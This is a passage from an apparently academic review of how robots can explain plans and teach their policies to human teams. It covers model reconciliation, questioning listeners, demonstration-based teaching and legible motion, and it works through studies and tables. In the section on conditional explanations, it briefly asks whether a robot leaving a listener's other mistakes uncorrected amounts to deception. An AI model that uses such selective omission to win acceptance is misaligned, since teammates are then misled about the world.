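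Sreedharan and colleagues set aside disagreements about what each action costs, and the argument assumes there are none. It also assumes that preconditions only require facts to be true, never false. Under these assumptions, checking each candidate set requires solving only one full planning problem, however many people there are. The other check steps through the robot's plan to see whether it works. The search always finds an explanation eventually, because correcting every difference would make all the models match the robot's.

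In the rescue scenario, the merged model treats the mistakes that the commander and the insider share, about P1–P9 and P2–P3, as certain. They disagree about P4–P5, so an open passage there is only possible. The search finds three corrections:

| Correction | Who needs it | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P4–P5 is open | The insider only | The robot can go straight on from P4 |
| P1–P9 is closed | Both | The robot can't take the route each of them expected |
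| P2–P3 is open | Both | The meeting at P4 becomes possible |

If the robot sends all three corrections to both people, they receive six items in total, or five if it leaves out the one the commander doesn't need. The difference is small here, but it would grow in a larger team with more varied mistakes.

### Mixtures that nobody believes

Merging people's models discards the information about who believes what. A merged model with k possible items represents 2ᵏ combinations of them. If two people disagree on ten items, they hold only two of the 1,024 combinations, but the explanation has to work for all of them.

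Merging the models can make an explanation longer than necessary. For example, suppose a short cut runs through two locked doors, so the robot has to take the long way round. The commander thinks only the first door is locked, and the insider thinks only the second one is. Both already expect the robot to take the long way, so it has nothing to explain. But the merged model treats both doors as possibly open. In the most permissive model both are open, so the short cut looks better than the robot's plan, and the search adds a correction that neither person needs.

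In the rescue scenario, Sreedharan and colleagues represent the state of passage P4–P5 with two separate facts, one for "clear" and one for "collapsed". The commander believes the passage is clear, and the insider believes it has collapsed. In the most permissive model the passage is both clear and collapsed, and in the least permissive one it is neither. The search therefore tests two models that nobody holds, though this does no harm in the example. The researchers acknowledge that merging can produce contradictions and expect the corrections to resolve them.

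The mixtures also matter for the method's main computational result. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the joint search with finding a separate explanation for every combination in the merged model:

| Number of models | One by one (seconds) | Joint search (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

With 16 models, the joint search takes less than a third of the time of 16 separate searches. This comparison is fair if the robot has one listener and can't tell which of the 16 models is theirs, but it can be misleading for a team. Two people who disagree on just four points can give rise to 16 models, yet the robot only needs to run two separate searches, one for each person. At the average of about 59 seconds per model, those would take roughly two minutes, while the joint search takes nearly five. On these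 figures, the two approaches take about the same time for a team of five people with different models.

Separate searches wouldn't produce a common explanation. But a robot could keep the single search and check each candidate set in each person's own model instead of in the two artificial ones. That would avoid the mixtures, but the robot would have to solve one planning problem per person for every candidate. This seems reasonable for a team of two or three.

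### Asking before explaining

When the robot is unsure what a listener believes, a conformant explanation covers every possibility, so it may include things the listener already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues measured this in simulation on 30 planning problems. For each problem, they created one artificial listener by deleting five random items from the robot's model. They then made three items uncertain, which left the robot with eight possible versions of that listener.

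The conformant explanations contained 112 corrections in total. The researchers count 51 of them as superfluous because they concern items the listener might already have known, and 26 of the 30 explanations contained at least one superfluous correction. The count of 51 is probably too high, since some of those corrections would have told the listener something new.

In a conditional explanation, the robot asks questions before it explains. For example, it might ask the commander whether she knows that the passage from P1 to P4 has collapsed. If she says yes, and the robot's plan is now optimal in every model she might hold, it can stop there, although leaving her other mistakes uncorrected raises the question of whether this amounts to deception. If she says no, it goes on to explain. The robot in effect prepares a tree of questions and corrections, and each answer rules out some of the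 models she might hold.

The robot also has to decide when a question is worth asking. Let a and b be the estimated costs of continuing after each of the two possible answers, with a the smaller. Sreedharan and colleagues score the question as a + γb. With γ = 1, both answers count fully, and the robot tends to give the full conformant explanation instead. With γ = 0, the robot assumes it will get the lower-cost answer. They used γ = 0.4 in their tests.

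An anytime explanation is for when the robot is short of time. The robot guesses what the listener believes about the uncertain items and finds corrections that would work if the guesses were right. It then checks those guesses with the listener. If any guess is wrong, the robot uses the answers to narrow the search and continues. If every guess is right, it can give the explanation immediately or keep looking for a shorter one.

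Added up over the 30 problems, the results were:

| Method | Corrections | Questions | Total messages | Median search time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformant | 112 | 0 | 112 | 114 seconds |
| Conditional | 89 | 49 | 138 | 229 seconds |
| Anytime, first solution | 81 | 60 | 141 | 21 seconds |

Asking questions avoided 23 corrections but required 49 questions. If answering a question takes as much effort as reading a correction, listeners would have been better off with the conformant explanation. Questions are worthwhile only if they are much easier to answer than corrections are to read, or if being told what they already know especially irritates people. The anytime version needed about as many messages as the conditional one but never took more than 30 seconds, while the other two sometimes took almost half an hour.

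These totals are only a rough guide because a few entries are hard to reconcile. In one Rover problem, the conditional method needed one correction and no questions. The conformant search is supposed to find the shortest explanation that needs no questions, but it gave two corrections for the same problem.

Questions are also less useful when the problem is that people disagree. In the rescue scenario, the robot already knows that the insider is wrong about P4–P5 and the commander is right, so asking them would tell it nothing new. If it were unsure what both of them believed, it would have to ask each separately, and the number of questions would grow with the team.

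A robot can also use an explanation that works for most of the possible models. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the models in which it makes the plan optimal, so a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. For one listener, a robustness of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success, which may be good enough. In a team, the models an explanation leaves out can belong to a particular person, and if that person is the insider, the robot doesn't get its tools.

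### What the method takes for granted

The guarantee covers only the models the robot starts with. If the insider also wrongly thinks that another passage on the route has collapsed, and the robot doesn't know this, he could hear all three corrections and still not expect the robot at P4. In 2017, Sreedharan and colleagues thought that none of the existing methods for learning people's models was quite suitable. Some needed examples of complete plans, which are hard to collect, and others questioned people so directly that they might be too intrusive.

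The robot's own model may be wrong too. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can explain only what it believes. If its map is out of date, a shared explanation gives every teammate the same error, which they are unlikely to discover by comparing what they were told.

The method also assumes that people take in every correction exactly as given and then find the best plan as reliably as the robot does. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the second assumption by accepting a plan that is within some margin of the best one in the person's model. That allows for people who can't distinguish a good plan from a slightly better one, but not for people who misunderstand or forget a correction.

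Even a perfect planner may not be able to predict the robot's plan from the explanation alone. The formula requires only that no plan is better than the robot's, so several plans may tie. If meeting at P3 were as good as meeting at P4, the commander and the insider could both accept the robot's plan as optimal while one of them expected the robot somewhere else. The robot therefore has to announce its plan as well as justify it.

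The robot has to run the search again for each new plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) note in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that the smallest explanation for a later plan can undo an earlier explanation. A team that hears many of these explanations gradually learns more of the robot's model, but the method doesn't choose corrections based on how well they would help people predict the robot's policy in general.

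### Tests with people

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in two user studies with a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each participant worked alone, so the studies don't show how an explanation works in a group.

In one study, 22 people played the robot's part. Each saw 12 plans and a teammate's out-of-date map, and marked changes on the map to convince the teammate that the plans were correct and optimal. The twelve participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had instructions to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest complete ones. So people could produce minimal explanations, but tended not to unless asked to be brief. The researchers had told everyone to explain by annotating the map, so the study can't show whether people would choose to explain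 plans this way.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They judged whether each of 12 plans, shown on a map that might be wrong, was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points to get an explanation, or skip the map without losing any. The explanation contained either the smallest complete set of corrections, every difference between the maps, or only the corrections that concerned actions in the plan. The last kind showed that a plan would work, but on some maps it couldn't show that the plan was the best possible.

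Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They also did so when the explanation could show only that the plan was workable, which suggests they used its content rather than approving any plan that came with an explanation. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

The accuracy results leave out everyone who didn't ask for an explanation, and no comparison group judged the same plans without one, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgements. Participants also assessed a plan they could already see, which is a different and probably easier task than predicting what the robot will do next.

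The results give some reason to doubt that people plan as well as the robot. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map, and about 40% of the time they failed to ask when it was not. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the missing requests mostly to limits on people's ability to reason about plans. Some of the unnecessary requests may have come from the scoring, since asking for an explanation lost participants far fewer points than making a mistake. Participants also believed that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

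Sreedharan and colleagues did not test conformant or conditional explanations on people. They argued that these have the same properties as the explanations they did test, and differ only in how well the robot knows the listener's model. This argument is reasonable for a single listener. With two listeners, one may sit through corrections meant for the other, and they may discuss what they have heard. The studies could not show whether either of these matters.

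### When people hold beliefs with different confidence

Later researchers have applied model reconciliation to problems other than planning. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, describe a version in which the AI and the person each have a knowledge base, a set of logical statements. Let KBᴴ be the person's knowledge base and φ the conclusion that needs explaining. An explanation has two parts, the statements ε⁺ that the person should add and the statements ε⁻ that they should drop, chosen so that

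(KBᴴ ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

In words, once the person has made both changes, φ follows from what they believe.

Vasileiou and colleagues then allow the person's beliefs to be uncertain. Each statement has a weight, and a possible state of the world is more probable the greater the total weight of the statements it satisfies. An explanation no longer has to prove φ. It has to meet two conditions:

- P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ), so accepting the new statements makes the conclusion more likely.
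- P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) > P(ε⁺), so giving up the old statements makes the new ones easier to believe.

The second condition addresses a weakness of the original method, which assumes that people accept whatever the robot tells them. In one of the paper's examples, the AI is trying to convince someone of b. It could say "a is true, and a implies b", from which b follows. But this person is fairly sure that c is true and that a and c can't both be true, so they give the AI's two statements only a 9% chance of being true together. If they first give up the belief that a and c exclude each other, the chance rises to 50%. An explanation that ignored this belief would be logically sound but probably wouldn't convince them.

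The framework has only one listener, and it still assumes that the AI's own model is correct and that the AI already has an estimate of the person's beliefs. But it suggests a problem with common explanations that the earlier method can't represent. Suppose the robot announces that P1–P9 is closed. The commander, who has only an old map, may accept this at once. The insider may think the robot is mistaken if he walked through that passage an hour ago. The same announcement could then change the commander's mind about where to meet but not the insider's.

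## Teaching a policy to a group by showing examples

A robot can show people what it does and let them work out why, instead of correcting their beliefs in words. The insider and the commander might watch it drive through a few different floor plans before the rescue starts. If they work out what it is trying to achieve, they can predict its route through a building none of them has seen, which corrections fitted to a single plan don't allow. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crew building shelters after an earthquake with a robot to fetch supplies. The robot handles rubble badly, has a limited range and may prefer to recharge when it can. The crew has to learn all this quickly and as a group.

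### Working out the reward from the route

Researchers usually describe a robot's goals with a reward function, which gives a score to each step it takes. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each φ is a feature of the step, such as whether it crosses mud, and each w is a weight, the number of points that feature is worth. The robot follows the route with the highest total. A person watching has to infer the weights from the route, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning.

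Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery robot that loses 3 points for each patch of mud it crosses and 1 point for each step. People watching it know that mud and steps both count, but not how much. Whenever the robot takes action a in situation s, and could have taken action b instead, the weights must satisfy

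w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) lists the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a and then follows its usual policy. The inequality means that the robot's choice scores at least as well as the one it passed up. Researchers call it a half-space constraint because it splits the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps the half that fits what the robot did.

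The same comparison works for whole routes. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change any route, so a person can set the cost of a step at 1 and measure mud in steps. Suppose they see the robot make two choices:

| What the robot does | Mud, compared with the other route | Steps, compared with the other route | What this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes round one patch of mud | 1 patch fewer | 2 more | Mud costs at least 2 steps |
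| Goes straight through one patch | 1 patch more | 4 fewer | Mud costs at most 4 steps |

For the detour, the difference in feature totals is (−1, 2), so the constraint is −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. With w_step = −1, w_mud is −2 or lower. The other choice gives w_mud + 4 ≥ 0, so w_mud is −4 or higher.

The penalty for a patch of mud must therefore be between 2 and 4 steps. This range contains all the weights under which the behaviour shown is optimal, a set known as the behaviour equivalence class. The true penalty is 3, but the behaviour would also be optimal if it were 2.5 or 3.5.

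Suppose one teammate decides that a patch of mud is as bad as 2.5 extra steps, and another decides on 3.5. Neither has misunderstood anything, and they will make the same prediction whenever the robot has to choose between one patch and a detour of two or four steps. Then the robot reaches three patches in a row, which it could avoid by taking eight extra steps. The first teammate counts the mud as 7.5 steps and expects the robot to go through it. The second counts it as 10.5 and correctly expects the robot to go round, since the true value is 9. Showing them this layout in advance would have prevented the disagreement, but the robot would have had to detect that their guesses could lead to different predictions.

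### Teaching one person at a time

How much a demonstration teaches depends on what the person expected to see. Someone who thinks a robot will always avoid mud, however long the detour, learns nothing from watching it take a two-step detour around mud, but will be surprised when it drives through mud to save four steps. The usual way to choose demonstrations doesn't account for these expectations, because it compares the robot's route only with routes that depart from it by a single action, and people often have other routes in mind.

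Lee and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the routes a person would probably expect and picks demonstrations that differ from them. They tested it on people who each learned alone, and analysed results from 212 of them. On hard tests, people who had seen these demonstrations predicted the best route 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had seen the usual kind. On easy tests, the people who had seen the new demonstrations did worse, at 83% compared with 90%, and there was no significant difference overall. The researchers suspect that the first few examples may have been too far from what people expected. Choosing suitable examples will be harder for a team, since an example that confuses one teammate may teach another nothing new.

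A teacher who chooses every example in advance also can't react when a lesson fails. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests between demonstrations. The program demonstrates one point, such as the limits on the penalty for mud, and then asks the person to predict the robot's route in a new layout. If they get it wrong, it shows them the right route, gives another demonstration of the point they missed, and keeps testing them until they get it right.

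To choose these examples, the program keeps a running estimate of what the person believes, using a particle filter. The filter is a large collection of candidate weights, each with a probability. After a demonstration, the candidates that fit it gain probability equally. The others lose probability, and those furthest from fitting lose the most. No candidate's probability drops straight to zero, so the estimate can recover if the next test shows that the person didn't learn the lesson.

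Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the teaching with 68 people in each. They measured regret, the points that the robot would lose by taking the person's predicted route instead of the best one:

| Version | Average regret |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and the right answers | 0.29 |
| The full cycle, with extra demonstrations and retests | 0.24 |

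The full cycle reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone. The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every version, so more teaching alone doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks, in which the robot had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching. Average regret on that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

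The participants didn't notice the benefit. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly across the three versions, which is another reason to test people's predictions instead of asking them whether they understand.

Regret also understates some prediction errors that matter to a team. Two routes can differ by a single point of reward but run along opposite sides of a building. Someone who predicts the slightly worse route understands the robot's goals quite well but will still wait in the wrong place.

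### When one set of examples can't serve everyone

In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) asked when a teacher can use the same demonstration for a whole class. Each learner watches a demonstration, infers the reward and then does the task with their own abilities. The lesson succeeds if every learner ends up with the policy that is best for them under the true reward.

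Their main example has two learners and two places to finish. One gives 1 point per step forever, and the other gives 2. From the start, a learner can go directly to the 1-point place or try for a halfway spot, which is one step from the 2-point place. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by γ, the discount factor. Learner A always reaches the halfway spot on the first try. Learner B reaches it with probability p on each try and otherwise stays at the start.

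With γ = 0.9, going directly to the 1-point place is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9 points in total. Trying for the 2-point place is worth

2γ²p / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p)))

This comes to 16.2 points for A, who has p = 1, and about 8.5 for B if B succeeds only one time in ten. A should therefore try for the better place, and B should settle for the other one.

The two learners' best choices differ when p falls below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11. Lopes and Melo's formula gives about 0.139 instead, but it seems to leave out the one-step delay in reaching the 1-point place, and it conflicts with their own condition for learner A. The argument works with either number.

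No single demonstration can teach both learners. B learns the wrong thing if the teacher shows the attempt to reach the halfway point, and A learns the wrong thing if the teacher shows the direct route. If the teacher leaves out the choice at the start, both learners conclude that the two options are equally good, and either may pick the wrong one.

Lopes and Melo then prove more generally that if a demonstration leaves out even one situation, one can construct two learners who will learn different policies from it. The proof sets up the problem so that the demonstration leaves out a situation X and shows only that X is better than another situation, Y. In X, going left keeps learner A in X and going right takes it to Y, while the reverse is true for learner B. Both learn that X is better and want to stay there, so A goes left and B goes right. Their policies differ only because their actions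 have different effects.

The theorem guarantees that such a pair exists for any incomplete demonstration, but it does not imply that every pair of learners will diverge. Lopes and Melo show that a common demonstration can work for a given pair only if the same policy is best for both. If it is, the teacher can always succeed by showing every situation, but the learners may still disagree after a shorter demonstration. They contrast this with earlier work by Zhu and colleagues on simpler tasks such as estimation, where one set of examples could teach very different learners if it was large enough.

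In their solution, the teacher works out the best policy for each learner, shows the whole class the examples that are right for everybody, and then gives each learner the rest privately. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, reach the same conclusion about shared demonstrations and develop this approach under the name SplitTeach.

Lopes and Melo tested the mixed method in simulation on four tasks. In the tooth-brushing task, one learner can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. In the addition task, one learner can carry a digit in their head and the other should write it down. The third task was randomly generated, and in the fourth the learners had very different discount factors, 0.9 and 0.01. Each cell in the table gives the average loss compared with the best possible result, followed by the teaching effort. Effort is the number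 of examples divided by the number of situations in the task, with an example shown to the whole class counted once.

| Method | Brushing teeth | Addition | Random task | Different discounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's examples for both | 4%, 0.5 | 5%, 0.375 | 4.4%, 0.83 | 49%, 0.4 |
| B's examples for both | 50%, 0.4 | 44%, 0.375 | 1.2%, 0.83 | 20%, 0.22 |
| Separate lessons | 0%, 0.9 | 0%, 0.625 | 0%, 1.67 | 0%, 0.6 |
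| Mixed method | 0%, 0.8 | 0%, 0.625 | 0%, 1.17 | 0%, 0.6 |

The mixed method always taught both learners correctly. It took 30% less effort than separate lessons on the random task and 11% less on tooth-brushing, but saved nothing on the other two tasks, where the learners had too little in common. The disadvantage of using one lesson for everybody varied a lot, and in tooth-brushing it depended almost entirely on which learner the teacher planned the lesson for.

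Lopes and Melo give an upper limit on how far apart learners' results can be when a class has to share one lesson. The limit grows with the difference between the learners' abilities, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so the limit is of little use unless the learners are very similar.

### Doing the task and predicting a robot

The insider and the commander only have to predict how the robot will do its job, not do it themselves, which removes much of the difficulty. A learner who can't hold two things at once needs a different way to brush their teeth, but the insider can predict whether the robot will climb over rubble without being able to climb it themselves. If everyone knows what the robot's actions do, they are all reasoning about the same abilities, so the same answer is right for all of them and the condition for a common demonstration is met. Lee and colleagues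 and Jayaraman and colleagues both assume this knowledge, since their learners know everything about the robot's world except the weights.

The difficulty returns when teammates have different mental models of the robot. Suppose the commander and the insider both see it go round a pile of rubble. The commander thinks it could have climbed over, so she concludes that it incurs a large penalty for crossing rubble. The insider thinks it can't climb, so he learns nothing about the penalty. Later, rubble blocks the only way to a trapped survivor. The commander expects the robot to climb over, because a rescue is worth the penalty, and the insider expects it to stop. The theorem allows such different predictions from the same incomplete demonstration.

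This problem is still easier than the one Lopes and Melo posed. The robot can correct a false belief about its abilities, perhaps by climbing something while everyone watches, but teaching can't give a learner a physical ability it lacks. Teammates also all need to learn the same policy. If the robot could show them what it does in every situation, they could all predict it from memory, whatever they believed about its reasons. A real robot can show only some situations, and it needs to know what people believe to choose them well.

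Lopes and Melo assume that the teacher already knows perfectly what the learners have understood. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) studies a teacher who has to infer this, and can only do so by picking a starting point and seeing what the learner does from there. The paper considers one learner, but a robot with a team could test each teammate in much the same way.

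### Teaching three people at once

Jayaraman and colleagues extended the cycle of demonstrations, tests and feedback to a group. Everyone sees the same demonstrations about one point, such as how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid rubble. Each person then predicts the robot's route in a new layout, finds out whether they were right, and sees the correct route if they were wrong. The group moves on to the next point only when every member has learned the current one.

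The robot keeps a separate particle filter for each person. It can also combine people's answers into a belief for the whole team, and the researchers propose two ways to do this. Let Pᵢ(x) be how well a set of weights x fits person i's test answers. In a team of three:

- The team common belief uses the product P₁(x) · P₂(x) · P₃(x), which is high only if x fits everyone's answers.
- The team joint belief uses the largest of P₁(x), P₂(x) and P₃(x), which is high if x fits at least one person's answers.

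Suppose one person's answers suggest they believe the penalty for rubble is between 2 and 4 steps, another's suggest between 3 and 6, and a third's between 1 and 3.5. The team common belief is the overlap, 3 to 3.5, and the team joint belief is the full range, 1 to 6.

The overlap contains only the costs that nobody has ruled out, so it is narrower than any one person's range. Jayaraman and colleagues describe this common belief as what every member believes, but that description needs some care, because only the second person in the example has ruled out costs below 3. A robot that treated the overlap as the team's knowledge would assume that all three people had ruled them out.

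Neither kind of team belief is common knowledge, because neither accounts for what people know about each other. The names can mislead, since Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues had earlier called the same two quantities common and joint team knowledge in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*.

Sometimes no weights fit everyone's answers. The robot then ignores whoever conflicts with the others and chooses examples using the overlap among the majority. It still waits for that person before moving to the next point, but for the moment its examples don't account for them, even though their expectations are the furthest from everyone else's.

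The robot draws eight sets of weights from one of these beliefs, works out what a person with each set would expect, and chooses the demonstration that should teach those people the most. The researchers compared four versions of this method, each using a different belief: that of the member who knew least, that of the member who knew most, the team common belief, or the team joint belief. In a fifth condition, the robot taught the three members one after another.

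They tested all five in simulation with four kinds of three-member team, ranging from all novices to all proficient learners. They ran 15 teams for each combination, or 300 in total. The simulated novices gave about 70% of their belief to weights that fitted a demonstration, and the proficient learners about 81%. The researchers estimated these figures from data on real people in an earlier study. Both kinds of learner got better at a topic with feedback, and they gained more from being corrected than from being told they were right.

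| | Group teaching | One at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of demonstration, test and feedback | 7.67 | 17.13 |
| Average knowledge at the end | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Group teaching took fewer than half as many rounds, and the small difference in knowledge was not statistically significant. Knowledge here means the share of a learner's belief placed on weights that make the robot's policy optimal.

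Group teaching saves the robot's time and gets the whole team ready sooner, but it takes more of the team's time in total. When the robot taught three people one at a time, each needed about 5.7 rounds on average. In a group, each sat through 7.67 rounds because they had to wait for the slowest learner. That comes to about 23 person-rounds for group teaching, compared with 17 for individual teaching. The difference may matter if people who aren't in a lesson could be doing other work, such as putting up shelters. The extra rounds may also help explain why learners in groups knew slightly more at the end.

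Among the four group methods, the choice of belief had no significant effect on the number of rounds or on average knowledge. This is a little surprising, because the choice did affect how informative the demonstrations were. Demonstrations based on the team joint belief were the most informative, since its wider range of expectations gave the robot more to contradict, and those based on the most knowledgeable person's belief were the least informative.

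The best method depended on how proficient the team members were. Teams of three novices learned more when the robot based its examples on an individual's belief, while teams of three proficient learners did better when it used a team belief. Mixed teams showed similar tendencies, but the differences were not significant. Designers therefore can't yet use these results to choose a method for mixed teams, which most need one that handles differences between learners. Jayaraman and colleagues recommend estimating how quickly people are learning and switching methods during the lesson.

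The researchers averaged knowledge over the team, so we also learn little from the results about the worst-off member. The simulated learners were equally ignorant at the start and differed only in how well they learned, so the simulation did not cover people who start with different mistakes, as the insider and the commander do. The learners also couldn't talk to each other. In a real crew, someone who passed a test could explain the answer to someone who failed, or a confident person could talk the others into a wrong answer.

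Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues had planned an online study to compare the same five conditions with people. The robot would teach each team until the team reached a goal, such as 80% of the possible knowledge, and participants would also rate their workload and understanding. In 2024, the researchers still described a study with people as their next step. No results appear to have been published, so the evidence for teaching a policy to a group this way comes entirely from simulation.

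### How people reason from examples

The simulations assume that everyone who watches a robot tries to infer its reward. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* gives some evidence on whether people do this. Each participant learned alone, and 25 of them had to explain their reasoning in writing as they predicted the robot's routes.

| What the person's explanations mostly did | People |
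| --- | --- |
| Weighed rewards and costs | 15 |
| Restated the task or the instructions | 4 |
| Said how confused or confident they felt | 3 |
| Referred back to earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Something else | 1 |

People who weighed rewards and costs generally made better predictions than others, though the other groups are too small for a firm comparison. The study treats this result as support for the assumption, and it is for most participants. But if three in five people reason this way, only about one in five randomly chosen three-person teams would consist entirely of people who do. Someone who copies earlier demonstrations may expect the robot to avoid mud because it did so last time, while a teammate who watched the same demonstration works out that the detour is now too long. The robot could accurately estimate the weights that best fit each person's answers and still not identify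 why they disagree.

The study mainly tested whether mistakes help people learn. It divided 39 people into three groups. One group predicted the robot's route in each test, and another also explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the right one. The groups did not differ significantly, either straight after the lesson or among the 30 people who came back a day or so later. Small changes between the two tests hint that these aids help people retain a policy, but with so few people, the changes could easily be chance.

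The wrong routes were the most common mistakes people made in Lee and colleagues' closed-loop study. One came from the belief that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps. Choosing the most common mistakes is sensible if team members tend to make the same ones. In the rescue scenario, the robot could use one wrong route to address the two mistakes both people share, but the insider's additional mistake about P4–P5 would need its own example, which would not help the commander. Wrong examples may also suit some teammates better than others. In mathematics lessons, they tend to be more helpful to students who already know a lot than to those who know little.

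## Choosing behaviour that several observers can predict

A robot can choose behaviour that people can predict from what they already believe, instead of trying to change those beliefs. If the commander expects it to take the main corridor, it can do so even if a side passage would be slightly quicker. The robot loses a little time but takes up none of the commander's, and this works even when the radio is down. It is harder with several observers, because the same movement has to make sense to people who may expect different things or see only part of it.

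### Explicability and legibility

Explicability is how close the robot's behaviour is to what an observer expected. Sreedharan and colleagues base it on the distance D between the robot's plan π and the nearest plan in Π, the set of plans the observer expects. In its simplest form the score is

E(π) = −min D(π, π′), over all π′ in Π

The best score is zero, which means the robot did one of the things the observer expected. The distance D can be based on the plans' costs, their actions or the situations they pass through. The expected plan may be impossible for the robot or have a very high cost, so the robot looks for a feasible plan with the lowest total of cost and distance.

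An AI can't choose predictable behaviour by judging each step as it comes, because one odd action can spoil a plan that was predictable until then. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the first two steps but are baffled by the last.

Legibility is how early and how surely an observer can infer the robot's goal. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, use a formula that goes back to work by Anca Dragan and colleagues in 2013:

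L = ∫ P(G | path up to t) · (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

G is the true goal, T is the length of the journey, and P is the probability that the observer assigns to G at time t. The factor T − t gives more weight to early moments, so the first half of the journey gets three quarters of the total weight.

To estimate P, the planner assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. If all the goals seemed equally likely at the start, then

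P(G | path up to t) ∝ exp(cost of reaching G from the start − cost of reaching G from here)

Suppose a robot starts 10 units from each of two doors and is going to the left one. If it drives straight there, it is soon 7 units from the left door and 8 from the right. It is now 3 units closer to the left door and 2 units closer to the right, so an observer gives the left door a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. Swinging out to the left makes the journey slightly longer, but it can put the robot 7 units from the left door and 9 from the right, which raises the probability to 88%.

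Explicability and legibility can therefore conflict. Suppose the commander sent the robot to the left door and the insider doesn't know where it is going. The insider can tell from the swing which door the robot is heading for, but the commander expected a straight line and may wonder whether the steering is faulty. A straight line would match the commander's expectation, but the insider would need longer to work out the destination. The conflict arises because the two know different things, even though neither has a false belief about the robot.

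### Two observers and two routes

Each observer i has their own set of expected plans and view of the robot, and so their own scores Eᵢ and Lᵢ. The planner can combine these scores by adding them, perhaps with weights, or it can choose the behaviour whose lowest score is highest. These are the same average and worst-case measures that apply to people's predictions in general, but here the planner uses them to choose what the robot does.

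Suppose the robot has two routes to the same place, and two observers read them correctly with these probabilities:

| Route | First observer | Second observer | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.65 |

Route A is better on average, but route B has the better worst case. Switching from A to B lowers the first observer's figure by 25 percentage points and raises the second's by 20. With a weighted average, B is better when the second observer has more than five ninths of the weight. That weighting could easily be right if the second observer has to meet the robot and the first is only monitoring it.

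If the robot has only two possible destinations, 0.45 is also worse than guessing at random. If the robot took route A, the second observer would predict the wrong destination slightly more often than the right one, which the average does not show.

If both people have to be right, B is probably better. When their errors are independent, both read A correctly about 43% of the time and B about 46%. If only one of them has to be right and can tell the other, A is better under the same assumption, because at least one person reads it correctly 97% of the time, compared with about 90% for B.

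The worst-case rule works poorly when one teammate is behind a wall and can't see the robot on any route. Their score is the same whatever the robot does, so the lowest score never changes and the rule no longer favours routes that are clearer to the others. It would be sensible to leave that person out of the scoring and send them a message instead.

### Planning a path for people who see different things

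Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, describes John and Mary standing close together in a cafeteria, waiting for a robot to fill their glasses with water. The robot starts with John and moves the pitcher straight towards his glass, which also brings it close to Mary. Each thinks the robot is coming to them, so they both move their glasses to help, and collide.

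Faria's solution is to define a movement's legibility for a group as the average of its legibility for each person, calculated from that person's point of view. Point of view matters because two glasses that look far apart from one side of a table may look almost in line from another. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) summarises one established way to allow for this, which is to project the path and the possible goals onto a plane facing the observer and calculate legibility there.

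Faria tested the group definition with human observers and found that they understood the robot's intentions better than when it planned for a single user. *Understanding Robots* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2021) likewise reports that its multi-party model helped each person understand more quickly and confidently. But the definition is still an average, so a robot using it could choose route A.

Yammanuru and colleagues deal with observers who see only part of the robot's path. Their planner works roughly as follows:

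1. List the robot's possible goals. Give each observer a region that they can see and a weight for how much they matter.
2. Start with a straight line to the true goal.
3. Make 100 randomly distorted versions of the path.
4. For each observer, keep only the stretches inside their region, and estimate from those how probable the true goal looks to them at each moment.
5. Multiply each observer's score by their weight, add the scores together and divide by the number of people who can see the robot at that point.
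6. Shift the path towards the versions that scored well, and repeat from step 3. The researchers did this 1,000 times.

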